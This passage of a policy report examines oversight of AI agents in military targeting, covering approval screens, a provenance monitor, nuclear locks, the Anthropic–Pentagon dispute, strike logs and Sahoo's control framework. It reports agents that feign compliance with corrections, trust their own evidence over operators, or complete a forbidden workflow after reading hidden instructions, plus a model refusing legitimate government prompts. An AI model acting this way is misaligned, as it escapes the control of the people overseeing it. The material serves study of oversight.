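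Directive 3000.09 already requires an autonomous weapon to stop or get operator input if it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area. Such limits matter because the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the International Committee of the Red Cross noted in a March 2026 paper cited in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). A drone limited to two hours over an empty valley can do less harm than one allowed a full day over a town, though this uncertainty remains.

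Keeping an agent that only advises on a network with no connection to weapon controls serves the same purpose as a sandbox. The Department of War has promised that Agent Network will not autonomously select or strike targets. If its agents cannot reach weapon controls, they cannot strike targets autonomously, whatever the model does. The promise not to select targets is harder to enforce, because agents can gradually select them through searches and rankings they are permitted to make.

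### What a machine can check

Even the simplest limits take something on trust:

| Limit | What software can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Whether the coordinates are inside the approved zone | Whether the map is up to date |
| Time | Whether the authority to attack has expired | Whether anything important has changed since approval |
| Target class | Whether the object matches an approved type | Whether the match is correct |
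| Weapon lock | Whether an authorised person has released the weapon | Whether that person understands the situation |

In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado after its computer misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The target-class rule was reasonable, but the misclassification let the aircraft pass the check.

Commercial agents have the same weakness. Yan built software that used a language model to sort agents' tools into categories, such as tools that delete data or spend money, and simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the software referred uncertain cases to a person, the share of tools that should have been stopped but could pass without review fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Referral did not catch tools that the model had confidently mislabelled.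 The tools in this test had honest descriptions, whereas an enemy would try to disguise a launcher as a lorry.

Other rules of war don't give software a definite fact to check. Civilians generally lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in fighting, and fighters gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight on, so whether someone is a lawful target can change within minutes. A camera may detect a rifle, but that doesn't prove the person carrying it is fighting, because in some places farmers and shopkeepers carry rifles too.

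Proportionality is even harder because a commander has to compare expected civilian deaths with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Software can check whether an estimate exceeds five deaths, but not whether five deaths would be excessive. It can still apply a casualty cut-off that determines who must make that judgement, like those US doctrine dropped in 2018. Such a cut-off is useful as long as staff don't treat every strike below it as acceptable.

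An easy check could replace the one that matters. Officers who described Lavender said that reviewers mainly confirmed that a target was a man. A machine could do that quickly and accurately, but the result would be almost no evidence of whether he was a militant.

Strict limits also block some legitimate actions. The near-absolute drug block in Philadelphia delayed treatment for four patients, and an area limit might stop a drone from following a launcher that has just left the permitted area. A commander may accept losing the launcher because it could be heading into a village, but should make that choice knowingly.

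### Permitted steps, forbidden results

Even a rule that software can check perfectly may fail if it covers only one action at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains hidden instructions and copies the raw invoices into a report. It then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The agent may send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The researchers call this a cumulative authorisation failure, in which an action that is permitted on its own completes a forbidden sequence.

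A study published in November 2026 tested whether a better approval screen would help. Each of the 80 volunteers used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for 960 in all. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
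| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the statement would show that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. This would not be marked as a violation, so the reviewer would still have to compare the planned action with the user's instruction.

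Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. After adjustment, people approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the statement than with the log, but this difference is uncertain, and the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Only 20 people used each screen, and none of them had to stay alert through hundreds of harmless requests, as a real reviewer would.

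Hossain and colleagues also let software make the decision. Their monitor records where each file came from and gives every new file the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it. It then compares the proposed action with the user's limits and labels it allowed, a violation, or, if part of the history is missing, unknown. In the test, the software blocked both violations and unknowns.

Without the block, two small language-model agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs. With it, they did so in 6 and 7, and each completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. In a separate test, the monitor caught 86% of cumulative violations. Its detection rate fell to 20% when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps, and to 64% when they hid part of the agent's activity. With part of the activity hidden, blocking every unknown also cut legitimate task completion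 to 77%.

The monitor is therefore more impressive than the approval screen, but it needs a nearly complete record. An armed force may have such a record of its own agent's steps, but it will rarely have one of what happened in a building before the agent started work.

### An agent that never fires

A targeting agent can cause a cumulative failure without access to any weapon. Suppose a commander tells an agent never to propose a building on the word of a single source. The agent finds an informant's tip that a house stores rockets, and then an intelligence summary that repeats the tip. It requests a drone flight, and an analyst who has read the summary labels the house a suspected rocket store. The agent ranks the house near the top of its list and cites three sources, although all three trace back to the same informant. The commander approves the strike, and a crew fires on the house.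 The agent is allowed to read reports, request flights and rank buildings, so every step it took was within its limits.

A monitor that traced where each source's information came from could show that the three sources had a single origin. The US reviewers who checked the Belgrade target in 1999 needed something like this, because some of their records came from the original mistake. Software is also well suited to enforcing the rule about sources, because it can count independent origins once it has the history, and it could enforce a maximum age for images too.

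Tracking ancestry is less useful for catching omissions. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school was in a tool that the targeting staff did not see, so it would not appear in the history of a proposed strike. A monitor could return "unknown" if the agent had not searched a required database, but only if someone had listed that database as required.

Ranking can do harm in a similar way. If an agent ranks 200 buildings and staff have time to examine 20, the order determines which evidence they see. The agent hasn't hidden anything, and ordinary permissions don't control whether a building is ranked 20th or 21st. A force could require staff to examine some lower-ranked buildings, or at least show the commander the evidence against each proposal. A cap on irreversible actions, sometimes called an irreversibility budget, would limit how many such errors accumulate but would not identify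 them.

### Rules written in advance

People can use standing rules to decide some cases before the pressure starts. But in Yan's August 2026 study of an assistant that handled email, travel and payments, people who wrote standing rules blocked less overreach than those who approved each action. The difference was about 20 percentage points after adjustment.

The rules had little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They chose "never" for only 16, but those rules stopped all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered. People with standing rules felt about as much in control as people without them.

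"Ask" was often a sensible choice, because a ban on all spending would have blocked the airport ride a participant wanted as well as the lounge pass they hadn't requested. But even for private information, where every action in the test was overreach, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned all of the later recruits to the group with standing rules. The participants also came from outside the software industry and were supervising a simulated assistant, whereas military lawyers and commanders write rules of engagement as part of their jobs.

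Those rules can have the same flaw. "Strike no unverified building without the commander's approval" is an "ask" rule, although it sounds strict, and the commander may receive hundreds of requests on the first night of a war. "Strike no building without an image from the past month" settles more cases in advance. A rule like that needs categories narrow enough for commanders to forbid those strikes without exception.

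### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have some of the strictest permission limits of any lethal system. Under the US two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the control centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

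A permissive action link is a lock that keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for US nuclear weapons in NATO's forces, partly out of concern about weapons stationed with allied units. Later versions also lock out anyone who enters too many wrong codes. Because the code comes from outside the unit, even a whole crew acting together should not be able to use the weapon without it.

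These controls check definite facts, such as whether the code is correct, but not whether using the weapon is wise. A US president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the crew's job is to confirm that the order is genuine.

Strict locks suit nuclear weapons because legitimate use is so rare. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, so a lock that blocks use by default causes almost no disruption day to day. People also have years to rehearse the procedure and decide who will hold the codes. By contrast, US forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the Iran war. If every strike had needed a code from Washington, the officials issuing codes would soon have faced approval fatigue or handed them out in bulk.

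Even nuclear forces have resisted locks that might delay a launch. The US Navy's submarine missiles had no permissive action links (code locks) for decades, because a submarine cut off by an attack might never receive the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said commanders had once set his missiles' launch codes to all zeros so that nothing would slow a launch, but the US Air Force denied this.

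A second key holder protects against a rogue or careless colleague, but not against a mistake both people share. In Skitka's flight experiments, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors. Two officers looking at the same outdated record of the Minab school would probably both have given their approval.

Armed forces could still use a nuclear-style lock for rare exceptions in conventional targeting. A strike on a site from the no-strike list already needs national-level approval, and software could withhold the coordinates from the weapon until that approval arrived. Unverified buildings could have a similar lock, and someone with access to other evidence could hold the key. If staff needed the key hundreds of times a day, the target list was probably not ready.

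### Limits that vendors set

Companies that supply AI models also impose limits through contracts. The biggest test of these limits has been Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

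Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Defense Department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the possible consequences of a mistake. At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

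The courts have split on the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and struck down one of them. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

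Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish the move while the litigation was still under way. Whatever the full court decides, the department can choose another supplier, as Lin's ruling acknowledged.

The dispute also showed that a vendor's terms can do little by themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used Claude. The government's version of the model scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the safeguard could not block anything.

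That finding weakens the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, but the appeals court's concern partly remains because a model's training can also make it refuse. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using the version built for government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the hearing in May. The government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models.

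Google reportedly accepted looser terms. Fudan University summarises an April Reuters report, based on one by The Information, about a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says the Pentagon should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The wording resembles what Anthropic wanted, but the word "appropriate" leaves much of the decision to the customer.

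By May, eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. The department can replace a supplier that objects because it has several others. The public has learned about such arrangements largely through leaks and lawsuits. The Intercept sued to obtain the records about four AI companies that Biddle (2026) drew on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

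### Who should decide what is lawful?

Those who want the government to decide have a strong democratic argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither voters nor soldiers choose a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A commander also needs to know before a mission what the software will do. If five suppliers each banned different uses, staff might discover a conflict during the mission.

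Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that it knew how its own models fail. Aircraft makers set operating limits, such as maximum speeds, for similar reasons, without claiming authority over air force operations. A use can also be lawful even when a model is too unreliable for it. US policy permits some weapons to select and attack targets without further human approval, so a contract for all lawful uses could allow a model to be used in a weapon before its maker considers it ready.

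The comparison with aircraft works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Whether Claude can tell a fighter from a civilian is partly a technical question. Anthropic has evidence on it that the Pentagon may lack, and test results could settle some of the disagreement. How much a government should be able to learn about its citizens is mainly a question for legislators and courts, though Amodei argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

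Fudan University suggests rules that neither the company nor the military controls. They would require review before use, logging during use and accountability afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told a Senate hearing in May that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating".

New rules would give the limits more legitimacy, but someone would still have to build the limits into the software on classified networks and check that they worked. Anthropic could not have done either under its contract. The department can do both, and so could an independent inspector with the right clearance.

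## What are logs worth after a lethal error?

An organisation can use a log of an AI agent's work to stop harm in progress, reverse it, learn from it, or find out who was responsible. An online shop that charges a customer twice can do all four with a few lines of data. After a lethal strike, nobody can use the log to reverse the harm, so the harm formula omits repair in such cases.

Logs can still serve their other uses, but each use depends on something besides the log. To stop harm, someone has to read the record faster than the attack unfolds. That was possible in Kunduz, where the gunship fired at the hospital for about half an hour, but not in Minab, where a survivor said the second missile came less than a minute after the first. To learn from a strike, a military has to find out who was in the building, which a list of coordinates and approvals does not show. To assign responsibility,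 it needs someone with a duty to read the record and the authority to act on it.

### What the Vincennes tapes showed

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser that was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed they were firing at an F-14 fighter that was descending towards them. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded what its sensors detected, and navy engineers analysed the tapes. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) compares the recorded data with the crew's account:

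| | What the ship reported | What the tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet at launch, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots at launch |
| Identification signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only a code of the type airliners use |

The tapes also helped to explain some of the mistakes. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport the airliner had just left. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen but left his equipment set to receive signals from around the airport.

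Investigators had more trouble explaining why four crew members thought the aircraft was descending. The navy's medical advisers suggested that an operator under stress had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. The inquiry also suggested that he might have confused altitude with range. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a simpler explanation. The captain asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474, but the computer had since given that number to a US Navy jet, which was descending. The inquiry's timeline shows track 4474 at 448 knots and 110 nautical miles away about two minutes before the launch. Part of the evidence for this explanation was therefore in the record from the beginning, but someone still had to recognize that it mattered.

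Investigators relied largely on the operators' conflicting memories of what they had said to one another. They also lacked the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage, which they had requested from Iran through diplomatic channels. With an AI agent, investigators might hope to learn more from the model's written reasoning, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that this reasoning has become a less reliable record of what a model is doing.

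The consoles had shown the correct altitude before the launch. The inquiry found that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. But he had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, he was busy with the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude. Kahn and colleagues credit the system with correctly identifying the plane as civilian. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was more cautious, writing in his review of the inquiry that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. It displayed accurate information that people had to interpret.

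The official record was wrong until someone read the tapes. The Vincennes reported 25 minutes after the shooting that it had destroyed an F-14, and its task force commander soon confirmed the kill. Nearly eight hours passed before a formal report mentioned that an airliner was overdue in Dubai, and even then the ship wrongly repeated that the aircraft had been descending. People were bound to notice soon that an airliner with 290 people aboard was missing, but if the victims had been a few people in a truck, the record might still list the confirmed kill.

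### Deaths that do not reach the record

Mistaken strikes can stay recorded as successes, as the Kabul strike might have. Military investigators may be unable to visit the site, and outsiders who can visit often lack access to the classified records that would show who attacked it and why.

Official and independent counts of civilian deaths can differ widely, as they do for the US-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The coalition has confirmed 1,437 civilian deaths. Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* estimates between 8,264 and 13,360, roughly six to nine times as many. Across the 34,790 coalition strikes Airwars lists, the official count works out to one civilian death for every 24 strikes, and the Airwars range to one for every three or four.

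Neither figure is a complete count. Airwars relies heavily on local reports and includes deaths it attributes to "likely" coalition strikes, so it may have blamed the coalition for some deaths that others caused. The coalition had flight and strike records that Airwars lacked, but it accepted few of the reports it examined. According to CENTCOM, the coalition finished assessing 125 reports in June 2018 and judged 16 credible, 106 non-credible and 3 duplicates. In March 2022, after more than eight months without a public assessment, it accepted 10 of another 68 (Responsible Statecraft, *US quietly releases new report on civilian casualties*, 2022).

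The coalition's "non-credible" category included reports that it had not disproved but that gave too little detail about the time or place to match them to a strike. Such details are hardest to get when a strike kills everyone who could have supplied them. The official total is therefore better treated as a minimum than as the true number.

If records of past strikes miss most wrongful deaths, a targeting agent tested on them will look far more accurate than it is, and an agent trained on them may learn to repeat the mistakes. Comparisons over time are also unreliable unless the method of counting stays the same. A command that introduces an agent and cuts its investigators in the same year may report fewer civilian deaths even if more civilians are dying.

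### What remains of the US reforms

The Pentagon's civilian harm plan of August 2022 was supposed to produce better records. Just Security reports that it required the department to place staff at its combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, to assess harm and study the civilian surroundings. The Army began building a shared database for standardised reports of civilian harm. Separately, federal law requires the department to have a policy that lets the public submit allegations and commands share lessons.

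The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May 2026 that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. But it had not fully met any objective when the plan's schedule ended in September 2025, although the Joint Staff says one was complete. The database was due to open in October 2025.

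Some of the problems predated the current administration. Offices struggled to hire qualified people, and the committee in charge did not specify who was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. In February 2025, two senior officials separately proposed closing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence or cutting it sharply. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had approved the cuts. The Army stopped funding the database, the committee stopped meeting, and one command had largely given up its civilian harm staff by March 2025.

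The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the center had nine staff left, down from 40 in January 2025. It also reported that the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up harm assessments. The assistant could help the remaining staff sort through allegations, but it cannot supply witness accounts and strike records that nobody has collected.

The legal duties remain in force, though in May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the requirement to run the center. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure that the department obeyed the law, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed one. The Joint Staff says the department's offices still meet their legal obligations.

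On the day the inspector general's report came out, the top US commander in the Iran war said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept. The cancelled database could have helped corroborate them. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) adds that the cuts have left victims without access to compensation and other amends. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported in August that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration of the programme.

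### How aviation learns from its records

Civil aviation makes better use of its logs than perhaps any other dangerous industry. In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Searchers recovered its flight recorders two years later, and BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, used them to reconstruct the last minutes of the flight. Elish (2019) retells the sequence in *Moral Crumple Zones*.

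Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose until the wings began to lose lift, which is called a stall. By then the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

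Investigators could hardly have learned this from the wreckage alone, and no witness survived. The recorders preserved the aircraft's data and the pilots' voices, whereas the Vincennes investigators had to ask the crew what they remembered saying.

Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, and courts deal with blame separately. BEA is independent of the airline and the manufacturer, whereas the admiral who led the Vincennes inquiry worked for US Central Command, which was responsible for the ship's operations. He still published findings that embarrassed the navy, so an internal inquiry can be candid, but its candor depends more on the people who run it.

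Airlines also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Similarly, the analyst's note about the Minab school did not reach the people choosing targets.

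The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to learn from mistakes and near misses. Pilots and air traffic controllers report them to NASA, which removes the reporters' names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, so a pilot cannot use a report to escape responsibility for a crash.

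Near misses would be especially valuable in targeting. If an officer discovers shortly before a strike that a supposed barracks is a clinic, the military learns of the mistake without having to visit a bomb site, and nobody has died. Staff could record what the agent proposed, who had already approved it and what exposed the mistake. They are more likely to do so if a report does not count against them or their unit.

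However, studying near misses cannot reveal the errors that nobody caught. Aviation also has advantages that armed forces lack. Everyone knows when an airliner crashes, investigators can usually reach the wreckage, and airlines, manufacturers and regulators all want to know why it happened. Aircraft design and training have also improved, so it is hard to tell how much of aviation's safety comes from its records.

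### Why hospital reports miss most harm

Hospitals adopted incident reporting partly to imitate aviation, but staff do not report most of what goes wrong. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Reviewers found these events in patients' medical records. In many of the unreported cases, staff had not thought the harm needed reporting.

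A low number of error reports can mean that a hospital is safe or that its staff report few of the errors that occur. The same would be true of a targeting staff that reported no errors by its AI agent. Hospitals can look for unreported errors by reviewing a random sample of patient records. A command could likewise choose strikes at random and investigate each one fully, including those that drew no complaint.

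### Who takes the blame

A log can also lead to unfair blame for the people named in it. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest human can take the blame when a complex system fails. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver.

One of her examples is Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps they needed. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had let a recurring filter problem continue. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the local police chief soon suggested that the backup driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to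 recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking.

The manufacturer took the blame for Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish observes that the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the company. This suggests that investigators should read the logs before the public settles on a culprit.

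The rules can also make the operator responsible by default. Elish points out that US regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the only fault under the rules is human. The Pentagon's assurance that commanders make every decision could have the same effect. A log that records only that an officer approved a target at 02:14 will implicate only that officer. Investigators could judge responsibility more fairly if the log also recorded what the agent showed the officer, what it left out, how many other targets were waiting and who had set the pace.

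The Vincennes case fits Elish's idea only in part. Time reported that the leaked findings blamed the sailors and not Aegis. The inquiry called the system's performance excellent, although it also proposed changes to the displays. But nobody was officially punished. The head of Central Command issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false altitude without checking it, and the defence secretary had the letter withdrawn. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs held Iran mainly responsible, for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Protecting operators from unfair blame can thus mean that nobody faces consequences.

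Military law relies on a named person because a chain of command works only if someone answers for its orders. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not clearly cover an agent's mistake. But commanders also answer for their own decisions, including the decision to use an agent they had reason to distrust. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since society cannot hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice, but she objects to holding only the nearest human accountable.

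After Minab, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called on the US military to publish its findings and to discipline or prosecute those responsible. It also urged investigators to ask what those people knew, or should have known, about the school. The targeting platform's logs might help answer that. If they show who dismissed the alerts about old intelligence, investigators could distinguish between an officer who approved a target without seeing any warning and a commander who saw the warning and went ahead.

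## Should oversight be rebuilt for lethal use, or some uses ruled out?

People who accept the same account of Minab can disagree about what should change. The US defence department would keep commanders in charge and treat AI as a tool for their staff. Some researchers want new controls designed for agents. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that certain agents cannot justifiably be used in the kill chain, and many governments want binding rules. These positions can overlap, since a law could require new controls or ban an agent. But they reflect different views of what a commander's approval can achieve.

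### Keeping command review

The department says publicly that commanders make the decisions and AI helps them decide faster. It has promised that Agent Network will not select or strike targets autonomously, and in its January strategy it treats slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. At UN talks in November, the United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

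There is a good case for this view. People bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the hospital in Kunduz and Zemari Ahmadi's car without help from a language model, so the fair comparison is between staff with AI and staff without it. Software that checked coordinates against the no-strike list might have saved the hospital. A missile-defence crew may have a minute to decide, and people it is defending could die while it waits for another approval. Military command also provides a named person with training, a legal duty and the authority to refuse, and any new system would have to recreate that role. On this view, Minab shows that commanders should act on the warnings they already get.

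The main objection is that nobody has published a comparison of wrongful deaths with and without AI. Even the record of strikes before AI is too uncertain to serve as a baseline, because official and independent counts of civilian deaths differ so widely. If AI halved the number of wrongful deaths, the records might not show it.

The existing review process also keeps changing. The US military has lost most of its civilian-protection staff while its pace of strikes has risen about tenfold, so anyone defending the process has to say which version is good enough. Central Command evidently thought the version it used in February was inadequate, since it added new checks afterwards.

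### Six ways to lose control of an agent

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) proposes rebuilding oversight around a set of measurements called the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework. Sahoo, a fellow at a Cambridge AI safety programme, complains that years of diplomacy have established that humans should control weapons, but not how to tell whether they do. The framework treats human control as a quantity that varies during a mission. Software would measure it and restrict an agent when control falls too low.

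Sahoo identifies six ways an agent can escape control. The examples in this table are hypothetical:

| Failure | Example | What the framework measures |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | An agent told to "secure the crossing" starts looking for targets there | How closely the agent's reading of an order matches the intended meaning |
| Correction absorption | An agent told to ignore a house agrees, then finds another reason to watch it | How much its behaviour changes, compared with the change the operator wanted |
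| Belief resistance | An agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's word | The largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any key question |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo | How much of a fixed "irreversibility budget" remains |
| State divergence | A commander gives orders based on an old picture of what the agent is doing | Time since the operator last confirmed the agent's state |
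| Cascade severance | One compromised drone acts strangely, others turn defensive, and the group stops taking orders | The share of agents that still respond correctly and follow their orders |

Some of these failures are less new than Sahoo suggests. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 was wrong about what the system would do next, which is a case of state divergence. But a missile battery could not accept a correction and then plan around it, as an agent can.

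Under the framework, developers build each safeguard, procurement agencies test it before purchase, commanders maintain it during missions, and regulators audit it. Commanders also send harmless test commands, such as a small change to a sensor's direction, to check whether an agent still obeys. The test commands must look like ordinary orders, because an agent that recognized them could comply with them and still resist real orders.

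Some of the proposed standards are loose. Before deployment, an agent would have to make at least 90% of the intended change after a large correction, such as an order to abort, but only 60% after a moderate one. If an operator told an agent to move ten cameras away from a house, and the test counted this as a moderate correction, the agent could leave four in place and still pass.

### Adding up what cannot be undone

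The irreversibility budget limits the total harm that an agent can make permanent before a person authorises it again. Each tool call gets a score between 0 and 1. Reading a database scores 0 because it changes nothing, and transmitting authority to release a weapon scores 1. If ι(a) is the score for action a, the total after t actions is:

I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

Each action the agent takes has a score. The commander sets a limit before the mission, and the agent must pause when its total score reaches that limit. This addresses a weakness in ordinary permissions, which usually judge one action at a time. Ten steps that each score 0.2 would reach a limit of 2, even though none would look alarming alone.

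The total counts actions the agent has already taken, which is a problem if one of them can kill. Even with a limit of 1, which a single strike would use up, the pause would come after the strike. In Sahoo's scenario each drone has a limit of 5, so an armed drone that used its budget only on strikes could authorise five before the budget alone stopped it. The framework would also restrict the drone to reversible actions once it had used more than 40% of its budget. Two strikes would use exactly 40%, so this restriction would begin only after the third.

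A force could fix this by checking each action's score before allowing it. Sahoo does want agents to show commanders their planned steps and how much of the budget each plan would use. A simpler protection is to give the agent no control over weapon release.

The budget is less useful for nominating targets. Staff can delete a proposed target, so ranking the wrong building first would presumably score close to 0, even if it strongly influenced the commander. Adding scores may also be a workable rule for deciding when to pause, but it doesn't measure harm, since it implies that five actions at 0.2 are as bad as one strike.

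### A score that falls from 0.92 to 0.58

The framework rates control on six measures, each from 0 to 1, and uses the lowest as the overall control score, because good communications can't compensate for an agent that ignores orders. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. From 0.6 to 0.8, the commander checks the agents more often. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.4, they need permission for each action. Below 0.2, they go into a preset safe state, such as returning to base.

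Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing:

| Measure | Start | 23 minutes | 28 minutes | 33 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of orders | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Response to corrections | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Agreement with the operator's beliefs | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Irreversibility budget left | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
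| Recency of last check-in | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Drones responding properly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Control score (the lowest)** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** |

After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing, and three drones treat the data as real. The commander checks on them more often and, five minutes later, orders every drone to ignore the supposed target. One of the three acknowledges the order but shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it. The score falls to 0.58, so the software limits all eight drones to reversible actions.

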